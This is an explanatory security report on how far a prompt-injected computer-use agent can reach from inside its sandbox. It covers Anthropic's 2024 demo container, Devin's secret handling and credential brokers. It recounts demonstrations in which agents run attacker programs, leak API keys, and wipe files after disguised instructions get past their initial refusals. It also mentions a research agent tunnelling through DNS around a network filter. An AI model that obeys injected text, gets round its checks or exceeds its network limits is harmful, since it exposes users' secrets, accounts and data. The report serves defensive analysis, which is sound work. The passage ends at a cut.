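# How far a hijacked computer-use agent can reach from inside its sandbox

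## Computer-use agents, sandboxes and what counts as blast radius

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Many can also use a command line. AI companies have offered such agents to the public since October 2024, and people use them to sort mail, fill in forms, install software and test websites. An agent acts on what it reads, much of which was written by strangers, so an attacker can sometimes take it over by leaving instructions where it will read them. Vendors therefore advise running the agent in a sandbox, which is any environment that limits what a program can reach, such as a container, a virtual machine or a rented cloud desktop.

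How much the sandbox helps depends partly on how strong it is, but more on what the user has put inside it.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its developer documentation. A user gives a task, such as saving a picture to the desktop. The harness, an ordinary program, sends the model the task and a list of actions it can request: take a screenshot, click at a pair of coordinates, type text, press a key combination, or scroll. The model replies with a request for one of them. The harness performs the action on the machine and sends back the result, usually a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next request. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

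The model usually runs on the vendor's servers and acts on the machine only through a harness, which turns the model's text output into clicks. A sandbox encloses the machine that receives those clicks, so it can limit the consequences of the model's choices but can't improve the choices themselves. The harness also needs a key to call the model, and if the harness runs inside the sandbox, the key is in there too.

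Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces step by step how the harness makes this possible. The harness keeps one list of messages, which starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It adds every result to the end and sends the model the whole list at each step, so a sentence from a web page reaches the model by the same route as the user's request. The list labels its entries by origin, but the labels only influence the model, and nothing enforces them. All four of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted text in this way, much as if an operating system let its programs share one memory. If an agent works from screenshots, the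 planted instructions can also be words inside an image, which don't have to appear in the page's code.

An attacker needs very little access to hijack a computer-use agent. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) limited their simulated attacker to what an ordinary website user can do, such as posting a forum comment, sending a chat message or sharing a file. In one scenario, an agent looks up how to install software and finds a comment that mixes the real steps with harmful ones. The attacks were research demonstrations, run in a virtual machine connected to replicas of real web platforms. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's task in 83% of end-to-end runs, and the later Opus 4.6 did so in 50%.

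Newer models resist hijacking far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports an attacker success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, or 4.1% within 15 when the agent worked through the screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

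Those attacks came from a fixed set that people had submitted to public competitions of the kind Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, which makes the test fairly gentle. An automated attacker that refined its attempts on the screen-based scenarios themselves still succeeded only twice in 2,800 tries. On coding tasks, a stronger attacker of the same sort succeeded in 57% of attempts, and in 13% with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on. Every success without the detectors came after a filter had handed the request to an older model, and Anthropic considers the set-up far more generous to the attacker than real life, because the attacker could practise on the same scenarios used for scoring. Still, many computer-use agents have a command line, so the coding result is hard to dismiss. Even a 0.1% success rate is a concern, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand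 inboxes, and about one agent in that thousand would obey if the benchmark rate carried over.

### Blast radius

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but the possible damage, which engineers call the blast radius, has grown because users give agents more access as the agents become more capable. For a computer-use agent, the blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change, spend or attack once the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It includes harm to the computer that hosts the sandbox, but other harms are often greater.

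Human supervision reduces the blast radius less than one might hope. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. This explains the interest in limits that hold whether or not anyone is watching.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel the agent's programs use. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file or send data over a network. The choice of kernel matters because a flaw in it can give a program control of the whole machine.

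| Type | What it separates | What it shares with its host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | One program and whatever that program starts, by rules on files and network | The kernel, the user's account, and every file the rules leave readable |
| Container | A set of processes with its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| gVisor container | The same, with a substitute kernel that answers most requests | The real kernel, through a much narrower opening |
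| MicroVM | A guest with its own kernel and a few simulated devices | The processor, and the hypervisor that runs the guest |
| Full virtual machine | A guest with its own kernel, disk and full set of simulated devices | The same, plus any folder or clipboard the user chooses to share |
| Cloud desktop | A whole machine, away from the user's own computer | The provider's hardware, network and account system; with the user's computer, only what the viewing program passes across |

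The process sandbox is the lightest type. Claude Code's version lets the agent read files but write only in the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. The agent may therefore be able to read a key in the user's home folder, in which case only the network rule stops it from sending the key out.

Containers start quickly and use few resources, but they share a kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all (Ghosh, 2026, *Tracekit Box*). gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which makes programs run somewhat slower. A virtual machine gives the guest its own kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel still faces the hypervisor. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, simulates only a few hardware devices, which leaves less code to attack. Its machines boot in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a fresh one.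 A full virtual machine is heavier but behaves like an ordinary PC, and its owner can save a snapshot and go back to it. Liao and colleagues ran their tests in one for that reason, and because it kept the agent's harmful actions off the host.

A cloud desktop is normally a virtual machine in a provider's data centre, which the user watches through a browser or a viewing program. This takes the agent off the user's own computer but puts it on the provider's network. The machine may have its own permissions there, and it may also be able to get temporary credentials from a metadata endpoint, a local address that provides information about the machine.

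Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor, which buyers may discover late. A company's security-monitoring software usually runs on the host and cannot observe activity inside a virtual machine. Enterprise customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, told Anthropic that the virtual machine confining the agent also blocked their monitoring.

### The wall and what is inside it

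People who ask whether a sandbox is safe may want to know whether code can break out of it and reach the host, or they may want to know what somebody put inside it, or connected to it, before the agent started. These two questions are constantly confused, and a good answer to one is almost no help in answering the other.

Sandboxes have usually, but not always, kept agents from breaking out. Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter on requests to the kernel) have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter it wrote itself. But when an outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in 2026, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

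An agent can do damage with what is inside its sandbox even if the sandbox has no flaw. In February 2026, in a test that Anthropic ran on itself, a researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came through the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak. The attack did not need to break through any barrier, so even the strongest virtual machine would not prevent it if it held the same file and had open network access.

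Ghosh, whose company makes a microVM sandbox for agents, points out that a working agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that each of these is also a way to do harm. Emptying the sandbox completely is therefore hardly practical, and nearly every sandbox in real use contains something worth taking. The only way to know the blast radius is to go through the contents, and six questions cover most of what to check.

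1. Which secrets were inside? A secret is a password, API key, token or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. An agent that can read one can send it away, and the thief can then use it from any computer. The usual remedy is a credential broker, a component outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests. In Ghosh's design the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and a program on the host swaps in the real key for named destinations.

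2. Which sessions were logged in? After login a browser keeps a session cookie, a token that lets its holder act as the user without the password. The attacker may not even have to steal it, because the agent can simply click around in the open account. Two-factor login often does not help, since the user has already passed it.

3. Which files were visible? This covers the sandbox's own disk and every mount, meaning a folder or disk of the host that the sandbox can see. Writing matters as much as reading. An agent that edits a code repository can change the scripts that run automatically on the next upload, and those run somewhere else, with other permissions.

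4. Where could traffic go? Egress is the network traffic leaving the sandbox. An allowlist restricts it to named destinations, though an approved destination can carry data out too. Filters also miss routes. Ghosh recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. The network filter did not cover DNS. That agent had no attacker behind it.

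5. What survived a restart? Going back to a snapshot wipes the machine, but saved disks, scheduled tasks and the agent's own memory notes may sit outside the snapshot. Anthropic warns that an injection that lands in such a place loads again each time the agent starts. Changes to outside accounts survive as well, whatever happens to the sandbox.

6. Whom could the machine attack? A sandbox has processor time and a network address, and an attacker can turn both on other people. For that the attacker needs command and control (C2), a channel for directing compromised machines, and ordinary outgoing web traffic is often enough to carry one. Other computers on the same internal network may be closer targets, especially if they trust their neighbours.

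### An invented case with no breakout

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm runs an agent in a virtual machine that has no flaw in it. The browser inside has an open session in the firm's webmail. A settings file holds one key to the firm's cloud account, so that the agent can upload reports, and nothing limits egress. The morning's task is to collect invoices from the inbox. One message contains text meant for the agent, and the agent follows it. With the wall intact, the attacker gains:

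- The mailbox. The agent can search years of correspondence and write to customers from a genuine address. It can ask other services for password resets and read the links when they arrive, which turns one session into several accounts. It can also set up a rule that forwards new mail to the attacker.
- Whatever the cloud key permits. If the key is a broad one, that means reading or deleting customer data, starting expensive machines on the firm's bill, and perhaps creating more keys. The attacker can copy the key and do all this from elsewhere.
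- A working computer on the internet. Open egress lets the attacker fetch tools, set up a command channel, send spam and probe strangers' systems, all from an address that leads investigators to the firm.
- Possibly the office network. Many virtual machines send their traffic through the host, so file servers and printers that accept any local connection may be within reach.

The virtual machine did protect the bookkeeper's own documents, the other programs on the host, and the passwords saved there. That protection is useful, but a stronger virtual machine would not remove any item from the list, while simpler changes would. A credential broker keeps the key from being copied, though the agent could still misuse it through requests the broker approves. A separate mailbox that receives only invoices makes the session nearly worthless to an attacker. An allowlist removes most of the third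 item and, if it covers local addresses, the fourth.

Deleting the virtual machine afterwards closes the command channel, but the copied key keeps working until someone revokes it, and the forwarding rule stays active until someone notices and removes it.

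## Anthropic's 2024 demonstration container

The bookkeeper is invented, but developers could start a similar real machine from 22 October 2024, the day Anthropic released computer use. They had to supply the computer for Claude to operate, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). The quickest way to get one was a single command for Docker, a program that runs containers. The command downloaded and started a Linux desktop with Claude already attached. Within days, two security researchers had each hijacked the agent in demonstrations on their own set-ups, with no real victim.

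### What the container held

The container ran Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, and had no physical screen. According to Durner's *Anthropic Computer Use*, one program drew a desktop in memory, others added windows and a taskbar, and a small utility simulated mouse and keyboard input. The agent had three tools, for operating the screen, editing files and typing into a shell (the text command line). The desktop included Firefox, and a remote-desktop server let the user watch the agent work.

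The demo's system prompt told the model that it had internet access and was free to install software. Willison had it install a video program and compile C code with a compiler already in the container. The prompt wrongly described the environment as a virtual machine. On a Linux computer, the container used the user's own kernel. On a Mac or a Windows PC, Docker normally runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so Willison, who used a Mac, had one more barrier between the agent and his computer than a Linux user running the same command.

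The container also ran the harness and the web page that showed the user what the agent was doing. A hijacked agent that could install software could in principle alter both, and the page would then be poor evidence of what had happened.

### The start command, option by option

The first option copies the user's Anthropic API key into the container as an environment variable, a named value that running programs can read. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so the agent's shell would have the key unless something removed it. Anyone who copies the key can run Claude at the user's expense, and the charges can grow quickly. Glama's *Computer Use by Anthropic* (2024) describes a trial in which one simple browsing task took 99 seconds and cost about $0.30. The demo also worked through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Users who chose one of those had to supply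 cloud credentials instead, which may permit much more than calls to a model.

The next option mounts a settings folder from the user's home directory on the host, so that the demo's settings persist between runs. The command doesn't make the mount read-only, so a hijacked agent can read, change or delete the folder's contents, including anything the demo loads from it at the next start. The choice of folder was sensible, though, because it holds the demo's own settings and the mount doesn't expose the rest of the home directory.

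Four further options publish ports. A port is a numbered entrance through which a program accepts network connections, and publishing one connects an entrance on the host to an entrance in the container. Glama gives the purpose of each:

| Port | What it serves |
|---|---|
| 8080 | The main page, with the chat and the desktop side by side |
| 8501 | The chat alone |
| 6080 | The desktop alone, in a browser |
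| 5900 | The desktop, for a separate remote-desktop program |

Users opened these pages at "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, but the pages were not private by default. Docker publishes a port on every network address the host has unless the user specifies a host address, and Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this "insecure by default". The start command specified no address and set no password for any of the four pages.

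The ports mainly let other people into the container, and add little for an agent that can already send traffic anywhere. Someone on the same café or office network could open the chat page and type a task, with no need for prompt injection, or take control of the mouse through the desktop page. A home router usually blocks connections from the wider internet, and a firewall on the host may block those from the local network. On a rented server with a public address, the pages could be open to everyone. Neither researcher tested this route; it follows from the command and Docker's defaults.

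The remedy is to write the host's local address in front of each port number, so that only the host can connect. In October 2024 this was incomplete, because before Docker 28.0 other computers on the same local network segment could still reach ports published that way. Version 28.0 fixed this and also made Docker drop outside traffic to unpublished ports, but it would not close the demo's four ports, which are published.

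The last option keeps a terminal attached, which doesn't help an attacker. More importantly, the command doesn't restrict where traffic can go, cap memory or processor time, or remove any of the privileges that Docker grants by default. Outgoing connections carry the host's network address, so the agent's traffic looks like the user's to the outside world. Containers on the same Docker network can also reach each other, so the agent may be able to reach a developer's test database in a neighbouring container.

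### Rehberger's demonstration

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested whether a web page could give him control of the agent's machine. He set up a command-and-control server, hosted a program online that would connect to the server, and sent the agent to a page he had written. He describes the result in *ZombAIs*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

The page got the agent to run a shell command on the first attempt. Getting it to download the program through the shell was harder, because Claude objected to the untrusted address. Rehberger then put a plain request for the download on the page, like those scammers use on people, and the agent downloaded the file through Firefox. It couldn't find the file at first and had to search the disk, then made it executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, and he opened a command line on the agent's machine.

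From then on, Rehberger could type commands himself, so the model's caution made no difference. He could read or contact anything the agent's shell could. If he used the published start command, that probably included the API key, because his program would have inherited it from the shell. He didn't report looking for the key, and he didn't try to get from the agent's machine to the host.

### HiddenLayer's file deletion

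On 24 October 2024 HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection against attacks on AI systems, published *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024). Martin played a user who asked Claude to open a PDF of set-up instructions and follow them. The PDF also contained an instruction to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. Martin then disguised the instruction, added a false assurance that it was harmless, and made the same request again. This time Claude wiped the file system.

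The files Martin destroyed belonged to the container, and a user could replace them in minutes by running the start command again. The exception is the mounted folder, because a deletion that starts at the top of the container's file tree normally continues into any writable mount. If the container was started with the published command, the deletion would probably have erased the settings on the host too, but Martin did not report on that folder. If the agent had been running directly on someone's computer with the same rights, the same PDF could have led it to delete everything on the disk.

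Neither researcher measured how often his attack worked, and both succeeded only after Claude had refused an earlier attempt. The model was a release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had marked as deprecated by 2025, so the two results are out of date as evidence of Claude's judgement. The container's configuration is still relevant, because what an attacker gains from a successful hijack doesn't depend on which model was hijacked.

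### The six questions

| Question | With the published start command | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | The user's Anthropic API key | From the configuration |
| Logged-in sessions | None at first; later, any account that someone signs in to | Glama found Firefox signed out |
| Files | The container's own disk and one host folder, both writable | Martin wiped the disk; the folder follows from the configuration |
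| Outgoing traffic | Any internet address, and probably the local network | Rehberger's program reached his server; the local network follows from the configuration |
| What survives a restart | The host folder and any copied key | From the configuration |
| Attacks on others | A machine with a compiler, open internet access and the user's network address | Rehberger gained control of such a machine but attacked nobody |

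The start command creates a new container each time, so Rehberger's program would not have been in the next one. The old container stays on the disk, stopped, until the user deletes it. For a fresh start, Glama advises deleting the settings folder as well as restarting the container, which is right for security too. A user who suspected a hijack would also have to revoke the key.

A container with fairly ordinary settings kept the hijacked agent from seeing the user's other documents, browser profile and saved passwords on the host. This protection was useful, but neither demonstration is evidence of how strong the barrier was, because both researchers achieved their goals inside the container and neither tried to break out.

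### Anthropic's precautions and the demo's defaults

On launch day, Willison found a red caution box about prompt injection in both the documentation and the demo's instructions, and the demo itself carried the warning "Never provide access to sensitive accounts or data". In a 2025 version of the documentation, Anthropic recommends four precautions: a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, no sensitive data such as login details, an allowlist of internet domains, and human confirmation of decisions with real consequences. Anthropic says the container is meant to prevent accidents and direct attacks on the system, and the other three precautions address risks that the container can't.

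The demo followed the first precaution only in part: it supplied the container, but the privileges were hardly minimal if an agent could install packages and delete operating system files. With fewer privileges, the agent could still have run Rehberger's program, which needed none beyond the agent's own, but Martin's deletion would have done less damage.

The container kept only some sensitive data from the agent. Firefox started without any signed-in accounts, so the agent could not reach the user's mail or bank, but the API key was inside the container from the start. Users who wanted more than a trial also had a reason to add their own credentials, since many useful tasks require a login. The documentation advises against sharing login details, but it also explains how to put a username and password in the prompt if the model needs them, and warns that doing so makes prompt injection more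 harmful.

The container had no allowlist of network addresses. Of the missing safeguards, this one mattered most for Rehberger's attack, which needed the agent to load his page, download his program and connect to his server. An allowlist that left out his addresses would have blocked all three steps. It would not have protected Martin's files, because the PDF was already on the disk and the deletion needed no network access.

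In Rehberger's account, the agent went from the link to a running program without anyone approving a step, and Claude's own refusals were the only check. A prompt before launching a downloaded program might well have stopped the attack, at least with an attentive user. In *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), Anthropic calls confirmation of high-stakes actions the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection. That is a strong claim given how readily Claude Code users approved requests, and it probably holds only if requests are few. The agent must also be unable to alter the program that handles confirmation, which is hard to guarantee when the harness runs on the same machine as the agent.

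Stricter defaults would have made the demo less convenient. An allowlist would have broken the open-ended browsing that people wanted to try, and requiring approval for every click would have slowed an already slow agent. The defaults were reasonable for a short trial with an empty browser and an API key with a low spending limit. They were a poor starting point for anything longer, but people used them as one. A user's *Docker Compose for Anthropic Computer Use Demo*, posted on GitHub, keeps the key variable and a writable settings mount, and publishes all four ports without specifying a host address. Modal, a cloud company, publishes an example that runs Anthropic's image in Modal's sandbox. This takes the agent off the user's computer, but the API key is still readable at runtime.

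Other developers ran Claude without the container. The *computer-use-mac-demo*, listed by Ecosyste.ms, gave Claude control of the user's own Mac. Its instructions repeated Anthropic's warnings and stated that anyone using the project was ignoring those warnings.

### The documentation and demo in 2026

Anthropic announced a new demo in May 2026, alongside its advice on best practices. The new version can send several actions in one request, such as a click, some typing and a key press, which saves time. Because a batch can complete a multistep task in one turn, Anthropic tells developers who ask for human approval to get it before each action, in its current documentation, *Computer use tool*.

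Classifiers now scan what the tools return, including screenshots, for signs of prompt injection. In the 2025 version, a classifier warning made the model ask the user for confirmation. Now it makes the model check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers who use Anthropic's official computer-use tool get this protection by default, but as of May 2026 those who had written their own screenshot and click tools had to apply for it. Even with the classifiers on, Anthropic still advises isolating the agent from sensitive data. It also recommends removing abilities that a task doesn't need, such as downloading files, which Rehberger's attack relied on.

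The layout has changed less. The reference implementation still runs everything, including the agent loop, inside one Docker container, with ports mapped for viewing. Unless a developer adds a credential broker, the API key for the model is therefore presumably still on the machine that the agent operates. Anthropic's Managed Agents service separates the harness that calls Claude from the sandbox where Claude runs code, but it did not support the computer use tool as of September 2026. Developers who want an agent to operate a desktop through that tool still have to make the separation themselves.

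## Devin: passwords and keys stored on the agent's machine

Cognition runs its coding agent, Devin, in a virtual machine in Cognition's own cloud, with a shell, a code editor and a browser. A hijacked session therefore starts on a machine separate from the customer's own documents. But Devin needs access to repositories, databases and test accounts to do a software engineer's work, so customers give it passwords and keys. A Devin machine could hold every credential a team had saved, whereas Anthropic's demo container started with a single API key.

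### How Devin received secrets in 2025

Customers could save a secret for their whole organisation or give Devin one for a single session, sometimes at Devin's request. Programs on the machine could read each secret as an environment variable, according to *Session-Specific Secrets*, a page in Cognition's older documentation. Secrets saved for the organisation were available in all its later sessions, so a session correcting a spelling mistake on a web page had the same database password as one repairing the database.

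For a secret that belonged to one repository, Cognition told customers to open Devin's machine, put the secret in an environment variable or a file, and save a snapshot of the disk. Every session that started from the snapshot got a copy of the secret.

Users could also give Devin login cookies and the seed that generates two-factor codes. If an agent can supply both the password and the code, the second factor no longer protects the account from someone who hijacks the agent. Cognition advised customers to provide codes only for accounts created for Devin, which limits the damage to what those accounts can do.

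### Rehberger's demonstrations

Johann Rehberger, who had taken over Anthropic's demo container in 2024, paid $500 for a month of Devin and tested it in April 2025. His attacks were demonstrations and had no real victim. He published the results that August in a series of daily reports on prompt injection. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) listed ten vulnerable tools by the middle of that month, so Devin was not unusual.

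In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger asked Devin to investigate an issue on GitHub, where developers store code and report bugs. The issue mentioned a support tool on a website he controlled. Devin followed the link, downloaded a program and tried to run it, but got a permission error. It then changed the file's permissions and ran it, which gave Rehberger a command line on the machine. Devin tended to cancel the program soon afterwards, so he set his server to send commands as soon as a machine connected. He found that this let him take secrets within a few milliseconds.

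An attacker didn't need to take over the machine, because Devin's ordinary tools could send the secrets out. Rehberger's slides for a December 2025 talk, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), list five channels:

| Channel | Result in the tests | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Devin sent its environment variables to an outside server | Nothing |
| Browser | Devin opened an outside web address with the variables in it, and in another test pasted Jira and Slack tokens into a website | Nothing |
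| Image in the chat | The chat loaded an outside image whose address contained the variables | Nothing beyond viewing the chat |
| Link in Slack | Devin posted a harmless-looking link with a secret hidden in it | Click the link |
| Public port | Devin put files from its machine on the internet | Nothing |

Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* covers the first four. In the shell test, Devin's first commands failed, and it corrected them until they sent the data. It sometimes refused a request that named the secrets, but complied when Rehberger worded it more vaguely. Slack was the best defended of the four. Slack normally fetches a preview of any posted link, which would have leaked the secret without a click, but Cognition had apparently turned previews off for Devin's messages.

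The port attack used a tool that lets customers try out a site Devin is building by publishing a program on Devin's machine at a public web address. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* reports that Devin at first refused to share its files this way, but complied when Rehberger split the instructions between two web pages. Nobody had to approve the step, and he saw no firewall rule limiting who could connect. He still needed a way to get the address out of Devin's machine, and used the chat image for that.

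Rehberger reported the flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer his later questions about fixes. He published his findings after more than 120 days. He had advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and to ask for approval of sensitive actions outside the chat. He also wanted the company to warn customers that any secret on the machine could leak, and that they shouldn't connect Devin to a private company network.

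### What Cognition has changed since

Devin no longer exports secrets to every shell. According to Cognition's current documentation, *Secrets & Site Cookies*, Devin gives each secret only to the commands that need it and types passwords directly into the browser. A hijacked agent that only lists its environment variables, as in Rehberger's tests, should now find far fewer secrets. Secrets for one repository also have their own encrypted store, and customers no longer have to save them in a snapshot.

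Devin decides which commands need a secret, so a hijacked Devin could presumably give one to the attacker's command. Customers can require approval before each use of an organisation or personal secret, but the setting is off by default. Organisation-wide secrets are still available in every session.

Administrators can now restrict sessions with reusable sets of limits, according to Cognition's *Security Profiles*. A profile can confine the machine to an allowlist of destinations, make repository access read-only, or remove the token for GitHub's command-line program. Devin can ask a user to add a blocked destination, but an administrator can make a profile mandatory so that no user approval can override its limits. Cognition's *Recent Updates* (2026) dates the general release of profiles to 7 August 2026, a year after Rehberger's posts. In November 2026, Cognition added an option to block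 images from other sites until the user clicks on them, according to its release notes, *2026* (2026).

These settings would have blocked most of Rehberger's channels, but a session with no profile runs without them, and he had asked for restrictions by default. His tests predate all of these controls, so they don't show how well the controls work. Devin can still publish previews of the sites it builds, and since September 2026, opening a preview link wakes a sleeping machine. If outsiders can open these links, a leaked one might still be useful to an attacker after the session becomes inactive.

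### How secrets gather on an agent's machine

A secrets manager handles only the credentials that someone deliberately puts in it. Others accumulate on the machine as the agent works. If a test reads a key from an environment variable, a package's installation script may be able to read it too. Package managers and cloud tools save login tokens in configuration files. Shells usually keep a history of commands, including any passwords typed in them, and browsers save logins. Git, which tracks changes to code, needs a credential to upload them, and developers often store it on the machine.

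Disk images preserve these leftovers, so they carry over into later sessions. Cognition rebuilds Devin's image about once a day by running set-up scripts, which can use the customer's secrets. It removes those secrets before saving the image, but Cognition's *Blueprint reference* warns that a configuration file stays in the image if a script has written a secret into it. Cognition explains elsewhere that the clean-up removes the secret files that Devin added, not files that the customer's own commands wrote.

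The reference instead recommends a special file that carries variables from one set-up step to the next, but the other page tells customers to keep credentials out of that file too. The stricter advice is better, because the variables in that file also reach the session.

Evidence that agents leak passwords and keys comes mostly from demonstrations. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes how Rehberger extracted a GitHub token from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that masked the token in its output. The masking caught only the token's original form, so an encoded copy got through. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports a test by the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They put an instruction in the title of a proposed code change on GitHub, and Anthropic's automated security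 reviewer posted its own API key as a comment. The same attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Because the key leaked through GitHub, an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped it.

Anthropic's internal phishing test measured how often Claude gave up cloud credentials, but only for one prompt and one set-up. None of this work counts real thefts or estimates how many agent machines hold secrets that shouldn't be there.

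### One repository token, broad or narrow

Suppose a company has 40 repositories and gives its agent a token that can read and change all of them and never expires. Each repository's build scripts can also use three other secrets, for example to publish the finished software. An attacker copies the token, and the company notices after 30 days. The table compares this case with one where the token works for only one repository and expires after an hour.

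| What the thief gets | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories to read and change | 40 | 1 |
| Further secrets within reach of the build scripts | 120 | 3 |
| Time before the token stops working | 720 hours | At most 1 hour |
| Repository-hours of access | 28,800 | At most 1 |

The thief would get the further secrets by changing a build script to send them out, unless the company requires someone to review such changes before they run.

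The last row makes the narrow token look safer than it is. An attacker can copy a repository in minutes, and a malicious change stays in it after the token expires. If the other 39 projects use code from that repository, the change may spread to them. For stolen or altered code, limiting the token to one repository probably helps more than limiting it to an hour. The time limit matters most when nobody notices that the token was stolen.

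Cognition puts all the repositories an organisation has configured for Devin into one disk image, and every session starts from a fresh copy. A hijacked session with a token for only one of the company's 40 repositories could therefore change that repository and still read the code of the other 39 from the disk. Each organisation on Devin has its own image, so a company could reduce this exposure by dividing its repositories among several organisations.

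### How a credential broker works

The credential broker in Tracekit Box, the microVM sandbox from Ghosh's company, is a detailed example from October 2026. With a GitHub token, it works like this:

1. The operator gives the token to a program on the host. The operator also names the one address that may receive it and the header that will carry it. A header is a labelled field at the start of a web request, and one of them normally holds the login token.
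2. The virtual machine gets a placeholder, which the agent's programs use as if it were the token.
3. The machine has no network card, so every request goes through a private channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up the destination and refuses internal addresses, including cloud metadata endpoints.
4. The proxy asks a separate program, called the signer, to allow the connection. The signer keeps a signed record, and the agent has no way to reach it. If the destination isn't on the allowlist, someone at the host has two minutes to approve it.
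5. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the token in the chosen header, encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub. It can do this because programs in the virtual machine trust a certificate that Box made for this purpose, which is valid only for the approved addresses.
6. The proxy searches GitHub's reply for the token and masks it, including several encoded forms, in case the reply repeats it.

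The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read. The placeholder may get out on encrypted connections the proxy can't read, but it is useless to whoever receives it. Box also deals with some of the leftovers described above. It leaves common credential files out of the agent's copy of the project, and it won't start if any remaining file contains a secret it is meant to protect.

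The published results come from the developer's own tests. In a run on 26 October 2026, Box passed all 13 end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the machine. In one check, a test server received the real secret while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the placeholder because it was in the wrong header.

Ghosh also tested the code with large numbers of malformed inputs and found nine faults, all since fixed. The worst could have let a request in an unusual form carry the real secret to another site while the record named only the approved one. A broker needs this kind of testing because it holds secrets and reads traffic from a hostile machine. Ghosh has not measured how much the proxy slows an agent down, or tested whether a capable agent told to escape the sandbox can do so.

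### What a broker cannot prevent

Even with a broker in place, a hijacked agent can do anything on GitHub that the token permits, such as downloading private code or deleting a branch, because the broker adds the token to its requests. Box controls which sites the agent contacts but does not check what the agent sends them. An approved site may also pass data on. Ghosh gives the example of a download service for the Go programming language, which fetches packages from addresses its callers choose and so can relay data to an attacker.

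Brokers like this also don't cover every kind of credential that customers give Devin. A password typed into a login page travels in the body of the request, where Box would block the placeholder. Even if Box allowed it, the browser would then hold a session cookie inside the sandbox. Box also doesn't carry SSH connections, which developers use to log in to servers, so it can't protect SSH keys by swapping them in. Customers whose tasks need these credentials have to put the real secret on the machine or not give those tasks to the agent.

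### Narrow scopes, short lifetimes and revocation

Because the broker passes on whatever the token allows, the token should allow as little as possible. Cognition recommends giving Devin its own account on each service, so the customer can set Devin's permissions separately from any employee's. An agent that only reviews code can work with read-only access. If an administrator removes the GitHub command-line token, Devin can still work with repositories through Cognition's connection, but it can't call GitHub's other functions directly.

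Some agents don't need a write token. Box returns the agent's work as a list of changes, and a program on the host checks every file before applying any changes. Changes to build scripts need explicit permission. For automated jobs on GitHub, Ghosh suggests three separate stages. In the first, the agent writes code while the broker handles the model key. The second runs that code without secrets, and the third holds the write token but runs nothing from the repository.

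Credentials that the task doesn't need should stay off the machine. Willison (2026) endorsed Rehberger's advice to keep home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials away from unattended coding agents.

A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. Since July 2026, Devin has been able to log in to cloud services with temporary identity tokens, so the machine needs no permanent cloud key. In such systems, the agent's provider signs a statement identifying the session, and the cloud service checks the signature and grants access for a limited time. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own limited token, which it can revoke without cancelling the user's login. An attacker who has only copied a token loses access when it expires, but a hijacked agent that can request new tokens keeps its access for as long as the session lasts.

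After a hijack, the customer has to revoke each secret with the service that issued it, because deleting a secret from Devin's settings doesn't cancel it. If a two-factor seed was stolen, the customer must set up two-factor login again. Recovery is much easier when there is a record of what the session could read and there are fewer secrets to replace.

An emergency stop like Box's can cut off later misuse, but it would usually come too late to protect a key that was already on the machine. Box checks for a stop every two seconds during a machine's first minute and every 15 seconds after that, while Rehberger needed only milliseconds to take Devin's secrets.

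## ChatGPT agent and Claude in Chrome: sessions that are already logged in

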